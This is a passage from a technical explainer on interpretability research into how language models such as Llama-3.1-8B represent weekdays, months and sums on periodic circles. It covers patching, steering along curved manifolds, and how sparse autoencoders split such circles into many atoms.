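Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but these swaps also showed that they produce different numbers after patching. Layer 18 therefore holds more than a position on a twelve-month circle, which would be the same for both sums.

The extra 100 was unexpected. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent the hundreds when it works with months, because the sums are always small. The periods could explain why the difference is exactly 100, because 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle whose period divides 100, including periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

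Patching also worked in the other direction. When the team copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. With patching at layer 18, the model gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks. For months, it did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention.

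The swaps also show where many of the model's mistakes occur. When the model gave a wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", copying its intermediate result into a plain sum still produced the right total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month, such as 30 into June.

For weekdays, however, the copied sums came out four too high when Monday was counted as 1, as though the model counted Monday as 5. Feucht and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that weekdays lack the standard numbering that months have. They corrected for the shift in their weekday tests, which makes those results somewhat less independent than the results for months.

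### Steering with probes for plain sums

If the intermediate result is an ordinary number, it should have the same periodic features as the answer to a plain sum. Feucht and colleagues trained a pair of linear probes for each period from 1 to 150 to predict the cosine and sine of the sum's angle, using only plain sums. Periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out. When they applied the probes to the calendar questions, the activations at layer 18 again formed circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

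They then used the probes to change the model's answers. "Four months after March" gives 4 + 3 = 7, or July. To steer the model towards June, they moved the activation to the angle for 6 on each circle. For a circle with period *T* and a target sum *n*, the new coordinates were

(*αr* cos(360°·*n*/*T*), *αr* sin(360°·*n*/*T*))

where *r* is the activation's original distance from the centre and *α* is a scaling factor. On average, the target answers became much more likely for months, weekdays and hours, even though the probes had never been trained on a calendar question.

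Steering needed a scaling factor of 10, so the edited activations lay ten times as far from the centre of each circle as usual. It worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". The experiment supports the claim that the periodic features affect the answer, but an edit this large can't show that they normally determine it alone. Patching is better evidence on that point because it inserts values from the model's own runs.

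For weekdays, the team steered only the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which together determine only the last digit of the sum. Sums of 3 and 13 have the same last digit but lead to different days, so the model presumably also uses some indication of size that this edit left unchanged.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The team next looked for the neurons in the layer-18 MLP that write to the subspace containing the answer to plain sums. They selected 28, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons, using a threshold they chose by eye. The same procedure selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

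| Accuracy | Normal | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the MLP set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months, up to 12 months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

These neurons account for most of the layer-18 MLP's contribution to the tasks. The model still does better than chance without them, so other layers must supply part of the answer.

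The neurons fall into groups by period. Those in the period-5 group, for example, become active every five steps as the sum increases, and they write to the plane where the probes found the period-5 circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the contributions of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow at roughly 144 degrees, the angle for a remainder of 2. The period-10 neurons produce an arrow at roughly 72 degrees in a different plane.

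Adding angles requires multiplication, and Llama's MLPs include a multiplication step. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function similar to a ReLU, and multiplies the two results. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the duration. In one of these neurons, the first factor is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when the duration leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large when both conditions hold, in which case the starting hour plus the duration also leaves a remainder of 1.

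Such a neuron could count as what Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic, since it detects a simple pattern in the inputs and favours matching answers. Together with the others in its group, it is also part of a calculation on a circle. For this layer, the two accounts seem to describe the same neurons at different scales. Two neurons with period 2, for instance, detect whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only these two shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring months.

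### What the weekday ring contributes

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by overwriting only the day's position on its ring. They made that change at the token that names the day, before the model had combined the day with the duration. If the edit changes "Monday" to "Friday", any later mechanism that adds two days will produce "Sunday", whether it rotates an angle or adds ordinary numbers.

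Patching whole activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B supports this order. The duration reaches the last token around layer 15, and the starting day arrives by about layer 18. After that, changing the activation at the day's token doesn't affect the answer. Engels and colleagues saw the effect of their edits fade at a similar depth. The best current interpretation is that the ring supplies the starting day, another mechanism adds the duration using circles with periods suited to decimal numbers, and a ring of answers forms only afterwards.

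Neither paper traces how a model converts a position on the ring into a number. A single neuron cannot separate odd-numbered days from even-numbered ones on a plain circle, so the model must use higher harmonics or do further processing before layer 18. Feucht and colleagues also do not establish how the model turns 14 back into "February". They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. Mistral 7B's failure on every question about "seven days" would fit the same mechanism, since that count always runs past Sunday, but the only evidence for this is that the two models make similar errors.

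### A curve that attention heads twist

In a different task, a model does compute by rotating the curve on which it represents a quantity. Text in emails and old documents often wraps at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text must predict where the lines break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Suppose lines can hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. If the next word is "aluminum", it needs nine characters, including the space before it, but only eight remain, so the model should predict a line break.

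The model must count the characters since the last line break. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a winding curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions, although a linear probe predicted the count with 98.5% of the variance explained. The curve is open, since a count of 150 is not next to a count of 1, but it bends and ripples much like a ring with higher harmonics. Replacing the count within these six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six dimensions harmed the model's predictions of line breaks much more than its predictions of other tokens.

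The model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, and its attention heads compare that width with the current count. How much a head copies from an earlier token depends on the dot product of the current activation and the earlier one, after each is multiplied by its own weight matrix. In some heads, these matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full.

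A simplified version with a single circle shows why a curve helps. If each character corresponds to 2 degrees, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. A head that rotates the count by 16 degrees aligns the two, giving a dot product of 1. For a width of 80, at 160 degrees, the same rotation gives only 0.5. If the model instead represented both quantities along a straight line, the product would be 42 × 50 = 2,100 when the line of text is nearly full and 42 × 80 = 3,360 when it has plenty of room. The nearly full line should have the larger product, and no rotation in one dimension could correct this.

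In the real model, the cosine similarity between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25 before the rotation, but within one of these heads it was close to 1 for the pairs that the head lined up. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate the space left more precisely than any one of them could. Late in the model, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single weighted sum is enough to determine whether the word fits.

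*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested the shape of this curve by fine-tuning a model to place its character counts on an idealised helix. This gave an average line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 when the target was an evenly spaced line and 4.6 when the model was fine-tuned on the line-breaking task itself. The helix was thus a better target than the line, but it did not capture everything the task requires. Before fine-tuning, the model followed the helix well only for counts between 20 and 150, where the helix explained 69% of the variance. It explained only 18% when the range extended to 300.

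## Moving a representation around the weekday ring

An attention head can rotate a curve because its weight matrices multiply the activation. Researchers usually steer a model by adding a vector to the activation instead, which moves it in a straight line. If the activation starts on a ring, this line immediately leaves the ring and crosses its interior.

### The straight path from Monday to Thursday

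Take the steering vector Thursday − Monday and add a share *α* of it to Monday. On a flat ring of radius 1, the activation is then at

(1 − 1.901*α*, 0.434*α*)

At *α* = ½, the representation is only 0.22 from the centre, at an angle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The path crosses the angles of the days in between, but so close to the centre that it represents them only weakly. If later layers score each day by the dot product with its position, Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20 at this point, and Monday and Thursday score 0.05. At a day's own position on the ring, that day scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62.

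When the three harmonics have strengths of 1, ½ and ⅓, the highest-scoring day switches directly from Monday to Thursday. At the midpoint, those two days each score 0.30, while Tuesday and Wednesday each score only 0.04. Higher harmonics make the days more distinct, so the average of two days resembles those two more than it resembles the days between them.

Increasing *α* further never moves the activation on to Friday, though it would if the days lay along a line. At *α* = 2, the activation is almost three times as far from the centre as the ring is, but its angle is still closest to Thursday's. The vector also doesn't work as a general "three days later" step, for the same reason that analogy arithmetic fails on a ring.

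Real weekday rings bend into further dimensions and have uneven gaps between days, so a researcher must find the ring's curve before moving a representation along it. If the ring were a perfect circle, changing the angle would be enough.

### A curve through the answers

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted such a curve in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and took the activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32, shortly before the model answers. They reduced these activations to 64 principal components and averaged the results for questions with the same correct answer. They then drew a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces, exactly through the seven averages.

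This ring represents the answer. The ring that Engels and colleagues overwrote represents the starting day and lies at an earlier token.

The team fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the seven days, with an eighth number for all other tokens. They measured how far apart two such lists *p* and *q* are with the Hellinger distance:

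*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2

Two lists that put all their probability on different days are at distance 1, whichever days they are. The outputs can therefore form a loop in calendar order only if the model also gives some probability to nearby days, which it does. Goodfire reports that when the model's output is Monday, Sunday and Tuesday are more likely than Thursday.

Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for a similar set of questions about months. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

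Part of the close match follows from the method, because distances along any two loops that visit seven evenly spaced days in the same order are proportional. The weekday comparison also included four extra points between neighboring days, which came from the splines and not from the model's own runs. The weaker match for straight lines is more informative. On a flat circle, straight-line distances would correlate at about 0.98 with distances along the circle, so the observed 0.89 and especially 0.53 suggest that the real loops bend well out of a plane.

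### Steering along the curve

To compare the two kinds of path, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps and recorded the model's output at each step, averaged over 16 questions. Along the curve, probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the team calls "teleportation". In some of their tasks, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer near the middle of the line.

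Both paths start and end at the same two averages, so the curve matters only for the points between them. Someone who just wants the model to answer "Thursday" can insert Thursday's average directly.

The team then measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. At each step they took the nearest point *q* on that curve and computed

−log(√(*p*₁*q*₁) + √(*p*₂*q*₂) + …)

which is zero when *p* and *q* are identical. The first two rows of the table give the totals.

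They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line. The paths they found resembled the activation curve more than a straight line does. The last two rows give this resemblance as *R*², where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
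| Distance from normal outputs, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Distance from normal outputs, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match between the activation curve and the path found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Match between the activation curve and a straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Letters and ages do not repeat, so their curves are open. Following the curve therefore helps because the curve bends, whether or not it closes into a loop.

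Steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components. Some of the improvement from steering along the curve may therefore come from leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

The test also depends on what counts as a normal output. The seven average outputs come from the model, but the curve between them is another spline. An output split evenly between Monday and Tuesday lies close to that curve even if the model never gives such an answer to a real question. Smooth steering therefore shows that the two splines match between days, but not that the model normally uses the points between days.

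### Evidence for time between the days

The best early evidence that the angle represents time came from Engels and colleagues. Their plots of Mistral 7B's layer 30 activations showed "very late on Monday" shifted towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. This is what we would expect, since Monday evening falls between Monday noon and Tuesday noon.

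But the team only made plots in this experiment. They did not move an activation between two days to see whether the model treated the time as later. Their earlier sweep across the disc in Mistral covered the gaps between days, but it recorded only which day became the top answer.

In an October 2026 preprint, Gupta and colleagues tested the idea directly and concluded that the ring is better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Joshua Engels and Thomas Fel, who each co-wrote one of the two papers the preprint reinterprets, commented on a draft. Other groups have had little time to examine the conclusions.

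### Steps at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues fitted their ring with the same kind of spline, but mainly at layer 2 and at the token that names the day. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" instead of weekday questions, because a question pushes the model to name one of seven days, and that alone could make the results look discrete. At the end of their sentences, the seven weekday tokens together had 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% where the model answers a weekday question.

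To steer a sentence about Monday, they replaced its activation *a* with

*a* + *s*(*u*) − *c*

where *c* is Monday's average and *s*(*u*) is the point on the spline at position *u*. They moved *u* around the ring at a constant speed and measured how the model's output and its late-layer activations changed. Both changed little near each day and quickly between days, so equal steps around the ring had very unequal effects.

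They also measured sensitivity, which is how much a very small change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. The Jacobian is the matrix that lists the effect of each number in the layer 2 activation on each number in the layer 28 activation. The square root of the sum of its squared entries measures sensitivity to changes in all directions. Earlier research had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie on plateaus, where sensitivity is low. If the points between the days were ordinary activations, they should lie on plateaus too.

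Sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B was instead lowest at the seven days. These low-sensitivity regions extended outward from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows the ratio of the model's sensitivity between the days to its sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
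| A random direction at right angles to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In the first two models, the effect is large along the ring but modest in other directions, and GPT-2 XL shows almost no effect except along the ring. We would also expect a strong effect along the ring if seven detectors competed to identify the day, since their balance changes fastest halfway between two days. The weaker effects in other directions are better evidence for plateaus, because moving at right angles to the ring does not bring the activation closer to another day.

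Another possible explanation is that the steps come from the vocabulary, which has a word for each day but none for the points between. To test this, the team removed the 14 tokens that spell weekdays from the output before calculating probabilities. The total change became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Randomly chosen sets of tokens showed the same pattern, and the tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern had nothing to do with weekdays. So the weekday tokens strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

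Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers do not fully understand what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. They add that the spline is only one way to join the days, and that a different curve might pass through less sensitive regions. They kept the spline partly because anyone fitting such a curve has to choose how to fill the gaps between days.

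### Why early and late layers differ

Steering was smooth at layer 28 and stepwise at layer 2, even with the same weekday questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. This is probably because little processing remains after layer 28, so the model converts the new activation fairly directly into probabilities, while the many more layers after layer 2 can amplify or remove a small difference between two days.

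A simple calculation shows how amplification creates steps. A quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday on a flat ring, Monday scores 0.97 and Tuesday 0.78. Suppose the odds of Monday over Tuesday are

exp(*β* × (Monday's score − Tuesday's score))

where *β* measures how strongly later layers amplify the difference. With *β* = 5, Monday's share of the probability is 72%, and it falls smoothly to 50% at the halfway point. With *β* = 30, Monday still has 99.7% a quarter of the way along, and nearly all of the change happens close to the middle.

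Gupta and colleagues have evidence for this account. When they steered at layer 2 and followed the effect through layers 3 to 31, the contrast between the days and the gaps became sharper in later layers.

However, the edits at layers 2 and 28 also differ in which token they change. The layer 2 edits change the starting day at the token that names it, while the layer 28 edits change the answer at the last token. On the weekday questions, steering at the starting day's token produced the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering at the last token did not work before layer 18 and reached 83% only by layer 31. Because steering works in mostly different layers for the two tokens, it is hard to compare layers while keeping the token the same.

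Both results can therefore be correct. Near the output, a point between two answers produces a mixture of them. Much earlier, at the token that names the day, the model mostly treats a point between two days as the nearer day.

### The hour of the day

If the ring represented time continuously, each day would cover about 51 degrees. With noon at the day's average position, a time near midnight would lie about 26 degrees away, roughly halfway to the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that gave a clock time and a day.

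Early hours moved the activation towards the previous day, and late hours moved it towards the next. But these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time caused similar shifts.

The model does represent the hour, but mostly outside the plane of the weekday ring. The first principal component of these activations followed the clock time almost perfectly, while the ring lay in the second and third. The plane of the ring contained 0.2% of the variation among the average activations for different hours.

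The small part inside the plane could still affect the model's predictions. To test this, the team gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted next. They took this average around a 24-hour circle, so that 23:00 and 1:00 average to midnight, not noon. They then steered the activation at "Wednesday" in three ways, with changes of equal size.

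| Direction of steering | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | less than 0.02 hours |
| A random direction at right angles to the ring | less than 0.03 hours |
| The difference between "late" and "early", without its part along the ring | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |

If the ring represented time continuously, moving halfway to the next day would add 12 hours. The change was about one minute, no more than a random edit of the same size could cause. The third row shows that the method can detect a change in the hour when the edit is along a direction that affects it. This experiment is the strongest evidence against reading the shifts in the earlier plots as time of day, because it tests whether the model uses those shifts.

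### Uncertainty about the day

A point between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The smooth mixtures that Wurgaft and colleagues found at layer 28 would fit this reading, since a point halfway between two answers gives some probability to both.

Gupta and colleagues tested where the activation lies when the text itself leaves the day uncertain, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The wording had five levels, from "always" one day and "never" the other to the reverse. The two days were one, two or three days apart, and there were 6,720 sentences in all. The team read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop and compared its angle with those of the two days.

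As the sentence became less certain about the day, the activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke rather than around the ring towards the other day. When both days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the sentence was certain. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle stayed about as close to the nearest day as before. Once the wording favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke and moved outward again as certainty grew.

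The model's activations shrank by a similar amount whether the two days were one, two or three apart, and they kept the angle of one of the days. Averaging the two days would have given a different result. On a flat ring, the average lies halfway between the two days in angle, and it is closer to the centre than a single day is, by 10% if the days are one apart, 38% if they are two apart and 78% if they are three apart.

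If half the activations lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, averaging them over sentences hides the split, because the average points towards Tuesday even though no single activation does. The team avoided this mistake by plotting the activations individually and averaging each cluster separately. They found the same pattern with five other kinds of wording, including percentages and odds. For neighbouring days, however, the two spokes were too close together to separate the clusters cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for the short gaps that a continuous ring would have to fill.

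Under Olah's scaling rule, a feature becomes stronger as its vector gets longer. The inward movement fits that rule, because the weekday vector shortens as the evidence weakens. But the vector shortened by only about a quarter when the sentence left two days equally likely, so its length is at most a rough measure of certainty here.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty has its own dimension in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked about durations of up to 20 days, which made the model less certain of the answer, and averaged the activations separately for short and long durations. The averages formed a series of rings stacked roughly into a curved cylinder. Steering around one of the first three rings still moved the model's answer through the days in order, but the probability was spread more widely on the rings for longer durations.

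### Weekdays in ordinary text

Factors other than time and uncertainty could also fill the gaps, so Gupta and colleagues looked at how activations from ordinary web text fill the plane. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, and used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring. They then plotted the layer 28 activations of the rest.

At first the gaps between days did not look empty, because activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Different contexts could be moving the day around the ring, or each context could be moving the whole ring to a different place.

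The team separated the two by changing only the last word. For each excerpt they made seven versions, one ending in each weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. If a context shifts all the days by the same vector, the subtraction removes the shift. If it rotates the ring, the rotation remains. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven clusters at the usual angles. To a good approximation,

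activation = shift due to the context + position of the day on the ring

This is an example of the addition rule. The ring moves with the context, so the gaps between days are empty only relative to the ring's position in that context. A Monday in one text can lie where a point between Monday and Tuesday would lie in another. Gupta and colleagues steered by the difference between two points on the ring, which keeps the shift due to the context. Writing a fixed position into the plane erases that shift.

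### A quantity with values in between

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be especially likely to show separate states, since the week has only seven named values. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison, because it used Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, to study a number that can vary gradually.

The prompts were long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution. The activations for different means lay along a smooth, strongly curved line. Changing the standard deviation while keeping the mean at 500 moved the activations along a second curve.

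Sarfati and colleagues then steered the last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700, aiming to stop at 500. Halfway along the straight line, the predicted numbers centred on 500 but were much more widely spread than the intended distribution. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100 while the mean moved. The midpoint has a clear meaning here, because the team could give the model an ordinary list of numbers with a mean of 500 and compare the result with the steered one.

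They also trained linear probes to recognise particular means and found that they could estimate the probe for a value from the probes on either side. For example, combining the probes for 300 and 400 approximated the probe for 350 well. The same method would fail for unrelated categories, such as cats and horses, because nothing lies between them. A probe that separated 300 from 350 worked poorly on means further along the curve, so no single direction represented the mean along the whole curve.

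The model does not always follow this curve itself. When the team switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the centre of the model's predictions soon moved to the new value, but the predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. A straight path is therefore a poor way to change only the mean, because it also increases the spread, but the model can produce broad predictions like these on its own.

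These results cover lists of numbers, not ordinary language. Sarfati and colleagues also did not measure how the model's sensitivity varies along the curve, so their experiments do not show whether the model responds evenly between two means or has plateaus there too. Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating their own tests on colour, which varies continuously.

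## What sparse autoencoders and probes make of a circle

If the weekday ring consists of seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, a sparse autoencoder can represent it exactly with seven atoms. Hues, dates and curve angles can fall anywhere around a loop, so no fixed number of atoms can represent them exactly if only one may be active at a time. A larger autoencoder reduces its error further by dividing the loop into smaller pieces, so a researcher who reads the atoms one by one sees many narrow features instead of the model's single circular one.

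### One atom at a time

A sparse autoencoder's atoms cannot have negative strengths. Suppose the data form a ring of radius 1 centred on zero, with every point equally common and one atom active for each point. An atom at angle 0 with strength *z* produces the point (*z*, 0). For a target at angle *φ*, the best strength is cos *φ*, which leaves a squared error of sin² *φ*. This error is small near the atom but rises to 0.5 at 45 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees the best strength is zero, so the error stays at 1.

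The autoencoder therefore needs atoms all the way round, each covering the arc closest to it. With *N* evenly spaced atoms, the mean squared error is

½ (1 − sin(2π/*N*) / (2π/*N*))

with the angle in radians. The middle column of the table gives the results.

| Atoms on the ring | Mean squared error, one atom active | Mean total strength, two atoms active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
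| 7 | 0.064 | 1.073 |
| 14 | 0.017 | 1.017 |
| 28 | 0.004 | 1.004 |

Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to about a quarter. If strengths could be negative, each atom would also cover the arc opposite it, and seven atoms would do as well as fourteen.

The gain per atom shrinks quickly. Going from 7 to 14 atoms saves about 0.007 for each added atom, while an atom for a new, unrelated feature of length 1 saves 1 whenever that feature is present. Using an atom to split the circle is therefore better only if the new feature is at least 146 times rarer than the circle. For the step from 14 to 28 atoms, it would have to be about 1,100 times rarer. Large dictionaries contain atoms for very rare features, so a common circle could end up with a few dozen atoms.

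With seven separate days, by contrast, one atom at each day reduces the error to zero, so an eighth atom can't improve it. The seven atoms also still reconstruct the days exactly if the ring grows or shrinks, because each day then moves along its own ray.

### Two atoms at a time

Two neighbouring atoms less than 180 degrees apart can together produce every point on the arc between them, so an autoencoder that may use two atoms for the ring can cover it exactly with three or four. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this contrast. Suppose a feature varies in all directions within *d* dimensions and has length *t*, and the autoencoder may use only *k* atoms for it, with *k* smaller than *d*. To keep every error below *ε*, it needs a number of atoms that is at least proportional to

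(*t*/*ε*)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*)

For a circle and one active atom, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes twice as many atoms, as in the table. When *k* is at least *d*, the proof uses only *d* atoms, but it allows their strengths to be negative.

A penalty on total strength favors splitting even when the reconstruction is already exact. A point halfway between two perpendicular atoms needs a strength of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, but an atom that points straight at it needs a strength of only 1. The last column of the table shows the average total falling towards 1 as the ring fills with atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a set of perpendicular atoms already spans the feature, adding an atom in any new direction lowers the loss, unless the penalty is too large.

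Their proof does not cover autoencoders that keep only the *k* largest strengths, so they tested those on artificial data. With 64 atoms active at a time, about 32 atoms accounted for 90% of the reconstruction of a 16-dimensional feature. With 32 active, it took 647. For four-dimensional features, the number stayed near 8. In this test, lowering the limit on active atoms broke up the features with many dimensions first, which suggests that a flat circle, with only two dimensions, is less at risk.

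### Atoms taken from other features

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly until dozens of atoms covered the circle. They worried that common manifolds might take up atoms that would otherwise represent rarer features.

In their model, the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*α*), and the loss on a feature with *n* atoms is proportional to *n*^−*β*. If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of features the autoencoder finds grows in proportion to its size. If *β* is smaller, most new atoms go to manifolds it has already found. In a simulation with one such manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

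A circle is a mild case because, with one atom active, its squared error falls as 1/*n*², so *β* is 2, while the paper's rough estimates of *α* are all below 1. The danger comes from manifolds with more dimensions. Michaud and colleagues measured a *β* of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of dimension six to eight.

Those spheres had a fixed radius. When the team let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the gains stopped at about two atoms per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against their worry, because real features also vary in strength.

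The encoder may explain the change. In the tested autoencoders, an atom becomes active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. On a ring of radius 1, an atom needs a threshold of 0.90 to be active only within 25.7 degrees of Monday. With the same threshold, it is active up to 63 degrees away on a ring of radius 2 and never active on a ring of radius 0.5. An autoencoder that keeps the *k* largest strengths compares atoms with one another, and the radius has little effect on that comparison, so the early plateau may not occur in autoencoders of that kind.

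Michaud and colleagues also looked for closely spaced atoms in published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Few atoms had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the autoencoder they examined more closely, those neighbours were never active. This is evidence against very fine splitting, but the check would not detect a ring of 14 atoms, whose neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of only 0.90. They leave open whether manifolds limit real autoencoders.

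### Capture, tiling and dilution

In Bhalla and colleagues' terms, an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it and has no more atoms than the manifold has dimensions in activation space. It tiles the manifold if different atoms cover different regions. Shattering is the cleanest form of tiling, with roughly one atom active per region. In dilution, several overlapping atoms are active at each point, and the whole set has many more atoms than the manifold has dimensions.

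They also prove when capture is possible. Suppose the manifold occupies *k* dimensions, *k* of the atoms span exactly those dimensions, and no two atoms in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above 1/(2*k* − 1) in absolute value. If the autoencoder's error on the manifold is small, those *k* atoms alone reconstruct it with an error of similar size. The theorem assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the atoms' strengths, which a trained encoder only approximates.

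For a flat ring, *k* is 2, so the cosine limit is ⅓. An ordinary autoencoder cannot meet this condition if the ring is centred on zero, because with non-negative strengths it needs at least three atoms in the plane, and any three include a pair whose cosine is at least ½ in size. It could meet the condition if all weekdays shared a component at right angles to the ring and at least 1.41 times as long as the ring's radius. Three perpendicular atoms could then produce every point with non-negative strengths. Whether an autoencoder can capture a circle therefore depends partly on how far the circle lies from zero.

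To see what autoencoders learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of them. They trained autoencoders with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once, and measured how well a few atoms could reconstruct each manifold. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active atoms. Unrelated manifolds shared atoms when fewer were active, and each manifold was spread across redundant atoms when more were.

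Even the best result cannot fully capture the manifolds, because they occupy 2.6 dimensions on average and a sum of four manifolds would need about ten active atoms. Another of the team's measures, which groups atoms by when they are active, gave its clearest results with about 8 to 16 active atoms. The best sparsity seems to depend on the measure, and nobody knows how many manifolds are active at once in a language model.

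### Results on Llama

The team then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, most of them with settings that allowed 64 to 256 active atoms. For each of several concepts, such as weekdays, colours, ages and years, they picked the atom that explained the most variance, then the one that explained most of the remainder, and so on. Averaged over concepts and autoencoders, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. The average includes many concepts that form lines or other shapes, so it doesn't show the result for circles alone.

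The splitting is clear for years, where some atoms were active on years with the same last digit and others on years in the same decade. No single atom would show that the years lie on a curve.

For weekdays, the team sampled points in the first three principal components and coloured each by its most active atom. The space divided into regions for individual days. Autoencoders that keep the *k* largest strengths divided it by angle, and those with a penalty on total strength divided it along straight boundaries. But seven separate states with one atom each would produce similar regions, so the plot is weak evidence that an autoencoder has broken up a continuous ring.

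### Which atoms belong together

If atoms share a manifold, a researcher has to find the whole group to see its shape. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by the cosine similarity of their directions, which works when many atoms are closely spaced around a ring. Their method links two atoms only if their directions are at most 60 degrees apart, so it would miss a ring covered by four atoms spaced 90 degrees apart. This could be one reason they found so few rings.

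Bhalla and colleagues group atoms by when they are active. They set *s*ᵢ to +1 if atom *i* is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. It gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

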